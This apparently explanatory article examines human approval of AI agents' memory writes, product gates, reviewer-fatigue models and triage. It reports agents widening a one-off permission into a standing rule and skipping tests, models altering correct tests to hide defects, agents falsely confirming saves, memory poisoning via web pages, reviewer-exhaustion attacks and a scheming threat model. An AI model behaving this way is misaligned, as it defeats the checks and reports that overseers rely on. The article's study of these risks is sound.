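# Human approval of what AI agents write to memory, and the burden of reviewing it

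## How agents store memories and why a bad entry matters

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools to carry out a task, such as fixing a bug or paying an invoice. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the minimal loop as retrieving context, planning, acting through tools, verifying the result, updating memory and starting again. The model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next. Anything the agent needs in a later session has to be stored outside the model, usually in a text file or a database, until the surrounding software gives it to the model again. This stored information is the agent's persistent memory, and a memory write is a single addition, change or deletion in that memory.

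Agents mostly decide for themselves what to write, and a note stays in effect until someone removes it. One proposed safeguard is per-write approval, which requires a person to accept each memory write before it takes effect. Critics doubt that people will carefully read a long series of these requests. Some would show people only the riskiest writes, and others would let agents save freely and have the stored notes checked afterwards.

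### From a stored note to a later action

Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, has a simple memory system. The company's *Persistent Memory* describes two short text files, one for the agent's working notes and one about the user. At the start of each session, the software copies both into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. A new entry is saved to disk immediately, but the current session keeps using the old copy, so the entry has no effect until the next session. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, loads only the opening part of an index file each session. Longer notes sit in separate files, which the model opens when it needs them. In both systems, the model receives the note as text alongside the user's request and is not forced to follow it.

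Changes and deletions can do damage too. Hermes once had a "replace" command that overwrote a whole entry. Models used it to swap a single phrase and deleted the other facts in the entry, so Nous Research removed the command.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the process into two equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

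At each step t, the agent receives an input xₜ, such as a user's message or the output of a tool, and holds the memory Mₜ. The function R retrieves whatever in memory is relevant to that input, and gₜ stands for the agent's current goals. The policy π, in practice a prompted language model, turns all of this into an action aₜ. In the second line, oₜ is what the environment returns after the action, and rₜ is any signal of success or failure. The function U then adds, merges, rewrites or deletes entries to produce the next memory, Mₜ₊₁.

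An agent's actions determine what it writes to memory, and what it has written shapes its later actions. Du concludes from this that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

Switching memory off would end the problem but make the agent much less useful. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) found that removing memory eliminated the cases in which it misled the model, but also reduced the model's use of the user's preferences to 2%. Du cites a benchmark of linked tasks across several sessions, on which completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a plain long-context model replaced an agent with active memory.

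### Who starts a write

Agents save some memories because a user asks them to. For example, when a user types "always use pnpm, not npm" (two package managers), Claude Code saves the preference. The user knows that a note should exist and roughly what it should contain. However, Nous Research warns that small models often confirm a save without making one.

The agent writes other memories based on what it infers during a task. Claude Code records corrections, working preferences and project decisions when it judges they would help in a future conversation, and Hermes does much the same. The user may notice a line such as "Saved 2 memories" or may miss it.

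Background processes make the remaining writes by rereading old sessions. Hermes runs a review after a turn of conversation. OpenAI's *Memories* describes an off-by-default feature of the coding agent Codex that extracts notes from a conversation once it has been idle for a while. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process that builds a new memory store from an existing one and up to 100 past transcripts, merging duplicates, replacing stale entries and adding new "insights". The old store stays intact, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it if necessary.

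*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this separation between proposing a change and committing it as the key safety mechanism of such "dreaming". It also describes a version in which the process learns to rewrite memory based on how well the agent does on later tasks. Task success alone does not reward the process for preserving the limits a user once put on a permission.

### One exception, stored as a rule

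Suppose a developer and a coding agent maintain an online shop. Before each release, the team runs staging tests, which try the new version on a copy of the live site. One evening the tests are very slow and the only change is a corrected typo on the help page, so the developer tells the agent to skip the tests and release the new version. The agent does so, then stores the entry "staging tests may be skipped when they are slow".

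The developer waived the tests once, for a change that could hardly break anything. The entry is quite close to what the developer typed, but it records the permission without the typo, the date or the developer's name. It also turns the slowness of the tests, which had made the developer impatient, into a condition that permits skipping them. Three weeks later, a colleague asks the agent to release a change to the checkout code. The tests are slow again and the note is in the prompt, so the agent skips them.

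*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) defines this failure. *Write-time overgeneralisation* occurs when the wording of a memory covers a situation in which the history of the original session doesn't warrant the behaviour. In the example, the history warrants the behaviour for one release, but the memory covers every release with slow tests. *Read-time overgeneralisation* occurs when the agent acts on a memory beyond its stated scope, for instance by taking "the user skipped the tests for a typo on 3 March" as a reason to skip them in April.

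Liang and colleagues tested how often agents broaden an instruction when they save it to memory. While agents did trivial coding chores, simulated users told them to stop asking for confirmation. Across five Claude models, 69 to 94% of the notes the agents saved stated a standing rule. A model acting as judge compared 599 notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes broader, by about two levels on a five-level scale. The researchers then loaded the notes into fresh sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in 66 to 81% of runs, compared with fewer than 1% without memory.

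Their experiment on software tests is the closest to the staging example. Agents first repaired tests that were out of date because the code had been changed on purpose, so updating the test was the right repair. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. In 82% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 with notes from ten earlier repairs changed the correct test so that it no longer caught the defect. The figure was 3% without memory and under 1% with raw transcripts of the same ten sessions, so for this model the notes caused the damage, not the experience they recorded. A note from a single repair session raised the rate to 54%.

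Results varied a good deal between models. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, hid the defect in only about 5% of runs. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its permission notes, yet its own test-repair notes raised its rate of hiding defects from 36% to 96%. Liang and colleagues built the scenarios to provoke the failure, so the percentages do not estimate how common it is in ordinary use. No person reviewed the notes, so the study does not show whether a reviewer would have stopped them.

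The loop can then reinforce the rule. If the checkout release happens to go well, the agent may store that too, and after ten lucky releases its notes would look like evidence that staging tests are unnecessary. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that agents underestimate a risk when their memories include only the times that taking it turned out well. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar drift, in which an agent solves a run of easy problems without its tool, learns not to use it, and later gives a confident wrong answer to a hard problem.

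### Where harmful entries come from

A harmful entry is one that is false, overbroad, unwanted or planted by an outsider, and that would worsen the agent's later behaviour. The staging note is an honest error. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes another, from a simulated science laboratory, in which an agent's memory came to recommend heat sources for every task that involved changing the state of a substance, including freezing. Entries can overstate certainty as well as scope. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

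Outsiders can also plant text in an agent's memory without having access to it. An agent that reads a manipulated web page during normal work may save a summary of it as an entry. That entry can affect which tools the agent uses weeks later, on an unrelated task.

The third source is gradual change in what the agent pursues, which may not be traceable to any single entry. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent whose records link refunds with good ratings, and which starts to offer refunds that nobody asked for. The paper also reports that a coding agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it gathered strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, with no change to the underlying model. That model dates from 2025, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

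Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argued more generally that accumulated beliefs and habits may shift an agent's effective alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what people intend. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a more extreme case, in which an AI that is aligned when deployment begins might become a consistent schemer, one that covertly works against its developers, through updates to its long-term memory. This is a threat model, whereas Shao and colleagues observed a change in conduct, which is less severe than scheming.

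### Why a stored error is worse than a wrong answer

A wrong answer appears once, next to the question, where the person who asked may well notice it, and closing the session usually ends the problem. A stored entry can come back in any number of later sessions, and the people affected may not know where it came from, just as the colleague with the checkout release never saw the typo. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so an entry can outlast the only record of the conversation that would explain it.

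Deleting a bad entry late may also not undo its harm, because other entries may already derive from it. An agent that skips tests writes new notes about releases without tests, and agents that share a store pass such notes around. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that distil skills from their own past work. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it.

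A person or a program can check an entry at three points. Before storage, the developer could read the proposed sentence about staging tests and reject it, or narrow it to the one release. Hermes offers this kind of per-write approval as an option, which is off by default. At retrieval, the agent could stop before the checkout release and ask whether the old exception applies. Liang and colleagues suggest asking such a question whenever an agent is about to take an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. In a later audit, someone could open the memory file and delete the line, though several releases might have gone out untested by then.

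### Three rates

Any argument about reviewers depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of proposed writes that are harmful. The approval rate is the share of requests that reviewers accept, whether or not they should. The catch rate is the share of harmful writes that reviewers reject, out of those they are shown.

In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 1,000 memory writes, of which 20 are harmful (a base rate of 2%), and three reviewers each review all 1,000.

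| Reviewer | Harmful writes rejected (of 20) | Sound writes rejected (of 980) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 98% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 20 | 98% | 0% |

Reviewer A is perfect and reviewer C is useless, yet they have the same approval rate. If b is the share of writes that are harmful, c the share of harmful writes that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound writes that the reviewer wrongly rejects, the approval rate is 1 − [bc + (1 − b)f]. With b at 2% and f fixed, raising c from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points. Nobody can work out c from an approval log alone, because the log doesn't show which writes were harmful.

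## The case for approving every write

The clearest arguments for per-write approval come from companies that have built it into their agents. These companies argue for it briefly, in manuals and announcements, and give no figures on how well their users review writes. Their arguments concern memory writes, and some would not apply to approving an agent's other actions, such as running a command.

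### Why ask before storing

The most basic argument is that a stored note lasts. A person reads a proposed entry once, and the decision then applies to every later session that would have loaded it. Suppose a harmful entry wastes h seconds in each of n later sessions, and reading a proposed write takes t seconds. With b for the base rate and c for the catch rate, review saves time overall when

b × c × n × h > t

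In a hypothetical case, 2% of writes are harmful, the reviewer catches half of them, reading each write takes 10 seconds, and an entry stays in use for 50 sessions. Review then saves time overall if a harmful entry wastes more than 20 seconds per session. A mistake that affected only one session would have to waste about 17 minutes to justify the same effort. This calculation ignores interruptions and sound notes that the reviewer wrongly rejects. It also assumes that the reviewer always catches the same share of harmful writes, although people may read less carefully as requests repeat.

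Entries are also short. Nous Research has Hermes Agent show the whole entry at the prompt because entries are "small enough to read in full". Its file for working notes holds 2,200 characters and typically 8 to 15 entries, so each entry is roughly 150 to 275 characters, or two or three lines. Skills, which are files of instructions for recurring tasks, are longer. A user who reviews one in a chat sees a one-line gist and has to open the full text separately. The argument from length therefore applies to notes but not to skills.

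When an agent proposes to store something about its user, such as "user prefers terse replies", the user can judge whether it is right better than any program can. Nous Research presents its approval setting as the remedy for an agent that has saved a wrong assumption about its user. The user has less of an advantage when the entry is about something else. One of the company's examples of a good entry gives the connection port of a staging server, which many users would have to look up before confirming the entry.

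The last argument is that an agent should have the user's consent even for entries that are true. A user with a gluten allergy, for example, may not want the agent to keep a note of it. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument for its chat assistant Claude, which by default stores nothing about subjects such as health, religion or politics, according to *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user can switch these topics on, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves something about one of them. Per-write approval goes further, because the user consents to each entry rather than to a whole category.

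Holding each entry back until someone approves it also keeps a user's silence from counting as consent. When an agent saves freely, a user who never looks at the memory has in effect accepted everything in it.

However, the person who approves an entry may not be the person it describes. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude remembers who the user's manager is and how she likes updates written. With an approval prompt, the user would have reviewed that note, but the manager would not. Likewise, in the staging example, the developer could approve the note, but the colleague with the checkout release would have to deal with the consequences.

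Companies also have a commercial reason to ask for approval. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) recounts that the company's coding agent used to save memories that users could inspect only by opening the raw file. Poor entries piled up, and users complained that they had no control. The company worried that users would stop trusting the agent.

### How the existing gates work

Hermes saves to memory without approval unless the user turns on `write_approval`. With the setting on, Hermes prompts the user during a terminal session to accept or refuse each proposed write immediately. On messaging platforms, in scripts and in the background review that runs after a turn of conversation, it shows no prompt and instead creates a staged write, a proposed entry kept outside active memory until someone decides. The user can list the staged writes, with those from the background review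 tagged, and approve or reject them one at a time or all at once.

Edits and deletions need extra care, because the entry they refer to may have changed by the time the user answers. Suppose the background review stages the deletion of "staging tests take an hour", and the developer then rewrites that entry as "staging tests take an hour and must pass before release". If the system applied the old approval to the new text, it would delete the requirement. Hermes records the full entry that each staged change targets, shows it to the reviewer and applies the approval only to that exact text. If the entry has changed, Hermes leaves the write pending instead of applying it.

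The background review stages its changes and deletions for approval even when `write_approval` is off, but it adds new entries without asking. So by default, Hermes protects existing entries better than it guards against bad new ones, and the note about staging tests was a new entry.

Augment Code lets users review memories from the chat before its agent saves them. When the agent finds something worth keeping, it drafts a memory, and a "1 Pending Memory" button appears in the summary of that turn. Clicking it opens a screen where the user can approve, edit or discard the draft. Augment Code's *Agent Memory Review* (2025) recommends the feature to "power users" who want to catch spurious entries as they arise.

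Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature of Gemini CLI, the company's command-line coding agent, that searches old sessions for facts and habits worth keeping. The feature is off by default and considers only sessions that contain at least 10 user messages and have been idle for at least three hours. A background agent reads the promising sessions and drafts changes to the memory files as patches, which show the lines to add and remove. By default, it drafts nothing unless the evidence is strong. The patches go to an inbox, and Gemini CLI notifies the user how many are waiting. The background agent cannot edit active memory itself, and the software applies no patch without the user's approval. Gemini CLI can edit the memory file directly, however, when a user explicitly asks it to remember something.

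GitHub Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, stores two kinds of memory entry. User-level preferences follow one person across projects, while repository-level facts go to everyone who uses Copilot's memory on a given codebase. Copilot saves entries with a tool called `store_memory`. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, the tool's permission prompt now shows which kind the entry will be. The user can then see who else will receive the entry, which they couldn't tell from its wording.

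How often Copilot asks is less clear. GitHub says the command-line version records a user's approval of a tool and doesn't ask again in the same project. Its description of this rule doesn't mention memory. If the rule covers `store_memory`, one approval would let Copilot save later entries that the user has never seen. In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, Copilot's memory is on by default. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* directs users to GitHub's settings to review and delete what Copilot has stored, and describes no approval step.

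### Products that save first

The most widely used assistants don't ask for approval before writing to memory. Claude saves topics during a conversation, and memory is on by default for individual plans. Users can read, edit or delete each topic afterwards. Claude Code also writes its own notes without approval, but it asks before loading instructions that a shared project imports from outside the working directory. Anthropic explains this as protection against files that other people have added.

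ChatGPT has moved away from relying on explicit requests to remember things. In 2024 it relied on strong cues, such as a user typing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which the company began to roll out in 2026, builds memory in the background from many conversations. OpenAI's reasons are that people mention useful things without asking ChatGPT to save them, and that saved notes go stale. Users can check the result in a summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave out details.

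In July 2025 Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, began asking users to approve memories generated in the background, "to preserve trust". Users could also edit the memories before the agent used them. It is unclear whether Cursor later removed the whole memory feature. A reply on the company's forum, in *Are my memories gone?* (2025), says Cursor intentionally removed it from version 2.1, but a later reply, in *Memory tool dissapeared*, says only the screen for managing memories was gone. In March 2026 Cursor's *Automations* announced agents that run on a schedule and use a memory tool to learn from past runs, but did not mention approval.

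| Product | Default | What the reviewer sees | Editing before storage | An entry nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Saves freely; approval is optional | The full entry, and the old text for a change or deletion | Not described | Stays out of memory if staged |
| Augment Memory Review (2025) | Review is part of the chat | The drafted entry | Yes | Not described |
| Gemini CLI Auto Memory | Off; when on, every drafted patch needs approval | Lines to add and remove | Not described | Stays in the inbox, unused |
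| Copilot's `store_memory` prompt | Memory is on for individual plans | Who will have access to the entry | Not described | Not described |
| Claude (chat) | On for individual plans; saves without asking | Short topic files, after saving | No, only afterwards | Stays in use |
| ChatGPT | Saves without asking | A partial summary, after saving | No, only afterwards | Stays in use until an update changes it |

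Holding back unreviewed entries can make an agent seem forgetful. If a user tells Hermes to remember something and it has forgotten by the next day, Nous Research's troubleshooting guide lists a write still waiting for approval as one of the possible causes. GitHub limits the opposite problem, entries that remain because nobody looks at them, by deleting any Copilot entry that goes unused for 28 days. An overbroad note may still remain if the agent keeps using it, since successful use can restart the 28-day period.

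The ability to edit a note before approving it is important. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, faulty notes usually stretched a real instruction too far. A reviewer who can only approve or reject such a note must either store the exaggeration or lose the useful part.

### The staging note at the gate

Suppose the developer from the staging example uses Augment's agent. The typo fix is live, and the summary under the agent's reply shows one pending memory. The developer clicks it and reads "staging tests may be skipped when they are slow".

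The draft looks right to the developer, who said something very similar a few minutes ago. The developer has to imagine the agent reading it before another release, perhaps one a colleague requested, to notice that the permission has no end date and that the draft doesn't mention the typo.

Discarding the draft would be a good answer, because the exception has served its purpose and no later session needs it. A developer who wants to keep something could change the entry to:

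"Run the staging tests before every release, even when they are slow. Ask the person responsible for the release before skipping them."

This version follows Anthropic's advice to make each instruction in the files that users write for Claude Code concrete enough to verify. The entry is safer without a note such as "we skipped them on 3 March for a typo", which the developer might add as an honest record but an agent could treat as a precedent.

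The other gates would have helped in different ways. Hermes would have shown the same sentence, but the developer would have had to reject it and ask the agent for a better one. If Copilot had classed the note as a repository-level fact, its prompt would have warned that every contributor could see it, which might have reminded the developer of the colleague. Gemini CLI would have waited at least three hours, and by then the developer might have forgotten why skipping the tests had seemed reasonable. Google cautions that the quality of its drafts depends on whether the model can tell lasting patterns from one-off incidents, and the staging note records a one-off incident as a lasting pattern.

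### What the reviewer needs

The developer stops the bad entry only if several things go right in succession. One way to write the catch rate is as a product:

c = a × v × k × s

Here a is the chance that the reviewer reads the entry, v is the chance that the text on the screen contains some sign of the harm, k is the chance that a reviewer who sees the sign knows enough to recognise it, and s is the chance that the reviewer then takes the time to reject or correct the entry. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If all four were 80%, the catch rate would be about 41%. The 80% is only illustrative, because the makers of these gates give no figures for any of the four.

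How much attention users give an entry depends partly on the design. Hermes prompts them inline for an answer, while Augment shows a button they can ignore as they keep chatting. Time is a problem for every design, because correcting an entry takes longer than accepting it. Reading the nine words of the staging note takes a few seconds, but working out what is wrong with them and writing a better rule might take a minute or two, with the next task waiting. Augment Code says its main technical challenge was showing users memories without interrupting their work.

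Reviewers know more about some entries than others. The developer knows why the tests were skipped that evening, but a manager who approved the same note at the end of the week might not. GitHub filters roughly for this knowledge by having Copilot create repository-level facts only in response to people with permission to change the code. Copilot also stores each fact with citations to the code that supports it, and checks them before using the fact. A person could check the citations too, but they would have to open the files, so a short entry would no longer save much time.

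A diligent reviewer can do least about the remaining condition, that the harm shows in the text. The staging note meets this condition, because its wording is plainly too broad once someone thinks about later releases. But a planted entry such as "the team uses this package for invoices" may look like any other project fact, and to spot the harm, the reviewer would need to know that it came from a manipulated web page. Hermes already blocks entries that match known attack patterns or contain invisible characters. This is useful, but the planted entries that still reach a reviewer are the ones that read like ordinary notes.

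## The case for asking people about only a few writes

Critics of per-write approval argue that people have limited attention, so each needless request makes them less likely to read the important ones. They propose estimating the risk of each write and showing people only the riskiest. Most of the work behind this argument concerns agent actions, such as running a command, and only part of it applies to memory writes.

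### Attention as a budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. One guard sends its reviewer five requests a day and the other sends five hundred. The reviewer with five requests reads each one, but by the three-hundredth harmless request the other reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and may approve a malicious action. The second guard may therefore be less safe, although it looks safer because a person checks more actions.

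AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives its customers similar advice about agent actions. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sets out three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It also takes medium-risk actions, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action.

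AWS also allows standing approvals, where a reviewer accepts a pattern once and later actions that match it go ahead. AWS says each one should cover only a specific command or resource, never a whole type of operation. The note "staging tests may be skipped when they are slow" works much like a standing approval without those limits.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* describes a different kind of triage for memory writes, in which software checks everything that enters memory, including tool outputs and summaries of older entries. The software blocks clearly harmful inputs, holds ambiguous ones for a person to review, and stores the rest.

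The staging note would probably pass these checks, since it contains no attack and fits the task the agent was doing. The three tiers for actions might miss it too, because saving a note looks reversible even though the untested releases it leads to are not. Anyone designing tiers for memory would need to consider what an entry could lead an agent to do.

*Magnolia* (2026), an agent framework for computational chemistry, comes closer to this. A researcher confirms each finding before the project keeps it, and a person must confirm again before a finding becomes a rule that loads at the start of every session. This doesn't reduce the reviewing, but a designer who wanted fewer requests could keep only the second confirmation, since a mistake there would affect the most sessions.

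### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan tested the budget argument in a simulation of agent actions. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends those at or above a threshold to a reviewer. After l reviews, the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action is

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention slips. The slope is the drop in reliability with each review after that, and r_min is a floor below which reliability never falls. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the formula gives:

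- 25th review: 1 − 0.02 × 0 = 1.0
- 50th review: 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5
- 65th review: 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2

The reviewer starts out perfect, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review, and catches one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Eighty-three of the actions counted as dangerous. A dangerous action gets through if the guard never sends it to the reviewer or if the reviewer approves it.

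| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest guard sends 80 of the 125 actions for review, and about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through. When the guard sends all 125, about 47 dangerous actions get through.

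The curve turns because each extra request adds less benefit and can make the review of other requests worse. When the guard sends few actions to the reviewer, many dangerous ones pass unseen, so sending more helps at first. But the reviewer soon tires. Summing the formula gives the equivalent of about 52 fully attentive reviews for 80 requests and about 61 for 125, so the extra 45 requests add the equivalent of only nine. Those 45 are also the actions that the guard scored as least risky. When a harmless one comes early in the queue, it pushes every later action back one place, so the reviewer is more tired by the time some dangerous actions arrive.

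The result therefore depends on the guard's ability to rank actions. If the guard chose at random, sending the reviewer more actions would always catch more dangerous ones on average, because even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, while an unreviewed action always gets through.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulates an attacker who submits many harmless actions before a malicious one. If the guard sends 88% of harmless actions for review, the reviewer has handled 44 reviews after 50 harmless actions, and the attack then succeeds about 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions, but about 250 are enough to tire the reviewer too. A web page that led an agent to propose dozens of trivial notes might have the same effect on someone approving memory writes.

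### When fewer requests catch more

Let q be the share of harmful writes that triage passes on to a person. Let c_few be the reviewer's catch rate when they see only those requests, and c_all their catch rate when they see every write. Triage stops more harmful entries than full approval when

q × c_few > c_all

Suppose an agent proposes 100 memory writes in a day, with the harmful ones spread evenly among them, and Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 has to approve them. The reviewer catches an average of about 56% of the harmful writes when reviewing all 100, but 100% of those among the writes it reviews when there are only 20. Triage that picks out 20 writes will catch more harmful writes overall if those 20 include more than 56% of them. If reviewers didn't tire, c_few and c_all would be equal, and triage could save time but never catch more.

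### How far reviewers really decline

Turan chose the shape of the decline without fitting it to data from people, and presents the result as a reason to run a human study. Turan also acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume a fresh reviewer catches everything. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught about 17% of dangerous agent commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This steep fall supports triage, but people caught so few commands even early on that perfect triage would still leave most of them uncaught.

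Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, directly tested the effect of making fewer requests. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. The 34 people who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another 44 were asked about only ten actions, which a language model had selected, and they blocked 53.9%. The ten included all seven overreaching actions, so q was 100%, but asking less still brought no improvement. It did cut the average time spent on decisions from 142 to 120 seconds.

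Eighteen requests is below the capacity of 25 in Turan's main example, so that version of the model predicts no difference between the two groups. Yan's experiment is therefore weak evidence against the budget argument at high volumes. It does show that people can make many mistakes after answering only a few requests. Another group, who wrote their own rules for when the assistant should ask, saw about 11 requests each and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions among them.

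Research on deferral, in which software learns when to hand a case to a human expert, has used a more detailed curve. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built FALCON, a system for classifying images. It counts the cases the expert has handled and decides whether the expert or an AI classifier should take the next one, within a set limit on the expert's workload. The simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then decline along an S-shaped curve.

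scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on about 409,000 decisions that players of a browser game made about an agent's commands. Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, which gives some support for a warm-up effect. They missed more towards the end of a session, though the clock running out may explain that rise.

In FALCON's simulation, sharing the work between expert and classifier was more accurate than giving all of it to either when the experts tired at a normal or rapid rate, but not when they stayed above 80% accuracy throughout. In both FALCON and Turan's model, then, the benefit of sending only some cases to a person depends on that person's accuracy declining. Neither simulation can show that real reviewers decline in this way.

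Zhang and colleagues checked FALCON against one human curve, from a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That decline is much more gradual than Turan's. If it was linear, recall averaged 72%, and triage would have to send reviewers more than 92% of the harmful cases to catch more of them than reviewing everything would.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a far larger study of the same task, followed 360 experts reading the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not change over 200 consecutive cases, although they read faster and raised fewer false alarms as they went on. An earlier Norwegian study found a decline of about 5% over the first 100 cases.

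Cancer was rare in the English data, at under 1% of women, so rarity alone doesn't make reviewers careless. But those reviewers were trained specialists who set their own pace, took breaks when they wanted and had no other task. A developer who gets a memory prompt while fixing a bug has none of these advantages. The decline is more plausible for that developer than for a radiologist, but how large it would be for memory writes is unknown.

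### Disagreement about what is risky

Triage also needs a standard for deciding which writes are risky. Turan measured agreement on the 125 actions with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more raters that is 0 when they agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The result was 0.52, usually described as moderate agreement. The most lenient rater called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

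However, a language model simulated all three raters, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer in turn. The figure shows how much the model's answers vary with its role. Human raters might agree with each other more or less than the simulated ones did.

In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) had two people judge 133 actual candidates for memory, taken from the records of coding agents. Each reviewer decided whether an entry was safe to store automatically, should be rejected or needed further review. They gave the same answer for 59% of entries, and Cohen's kappa, the equivalent statistic for two raters, was only 0.21. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a suspicious entry or look into it further, and they never agreed that an entry was safe to store. This disagreement affects triage less than the low kappa suggests, because rejecting an entry and reviewing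 it further would both have kept it out of memory for the time being.

### Trust in whatever does the selecting

Defenders of full approval reply that triage only moves trust from the reviewer to whatever selects the writes for review. If the selector lets a bad write through, no reviewer sees it.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, develop this objection for agent actions. When a language model is the selector, text that an attacker plants to mislead the agent may also mislead the selector. The selector also has to infer what the user wants from instructions that often don't state it. Wang and colleagues still propose automatic filtering combined with human judgment on selected cases, rather than human approval of everything, and they describe users worn down into "OK-button machines."

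AWS tries to avoid the circularity by using fixed rules to make the final classification. A language model that has read the same untrusted content may suggest a classification, but the rules must check it. Rules work well against planted entries because they can hold back anything that came from a web page. They work less well for the staging note, which came from the developer's own session and is harmful only because of what it means. A language model could detect that the note's wording is too broad, but it is also easier to mislead, so a memory gate probably needs both rules and a model.

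The user may not know what the selector is doing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Claude's chat assistant created an email draft without asking, even though its email permission was set to "Needs approval". A similar problem could arise with *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory in which a single write can carry a flag that requires approval. In its example, the flag is part of the agent's own request to save, so if a developer lets the model set the flag, the agent decides which of its writes need approval.

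Selectors can still do better than tired people. In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, and Claude Code now uses it by default on most plans. However, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

The evidence on memory writes is more mixed. Qi and colleagues took 120 candidate entries from their own project's records, and people judged 53 of them unfit to store. A language model judging the entries sent 45 to a person and stored 72, including seven unfit ones. A more cautious method, which checks whether apparently separate observations share a source, stored only one unfit entry but sent 83 to a person. By Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would reach the floor well before finishing those 83.

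The cautious approach did worse on the 133 entries from other coding agents. An automatic check would have stored 11 of them and held back the other 122. The human reviewers rejected all 11, which included boilerplate text and notes about a single debugging session. A user who saw only the entries the check flagged would have had no chance to reject those 11.

Triage by risk also means that users don't consent to each entry. A selector that flags only harmful errors would store a correct note about a user's gluten allergy without asking, unless it had a separate rule for sensitive subjects.

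## The case for saving freely and checking later

Some designers would let the agent save entries without prior approval, check an entry when the agent is about to rely on it, and leave people to correct or delete entries that turn out to be wrong. They think people who review entries before they are stored spend most of their effort on ones that will never matter, and can't tell which ones will. The evidence for this position mostly concerns memory entries, not agent actions.

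### How much of memory goes unused

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Kiran Garimella used a language model to label 12,112 memories that 766 ChatGPT users had donated. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them, so asking users to approve each one would have meant thousands of prompts about notes they had apparently not requested.

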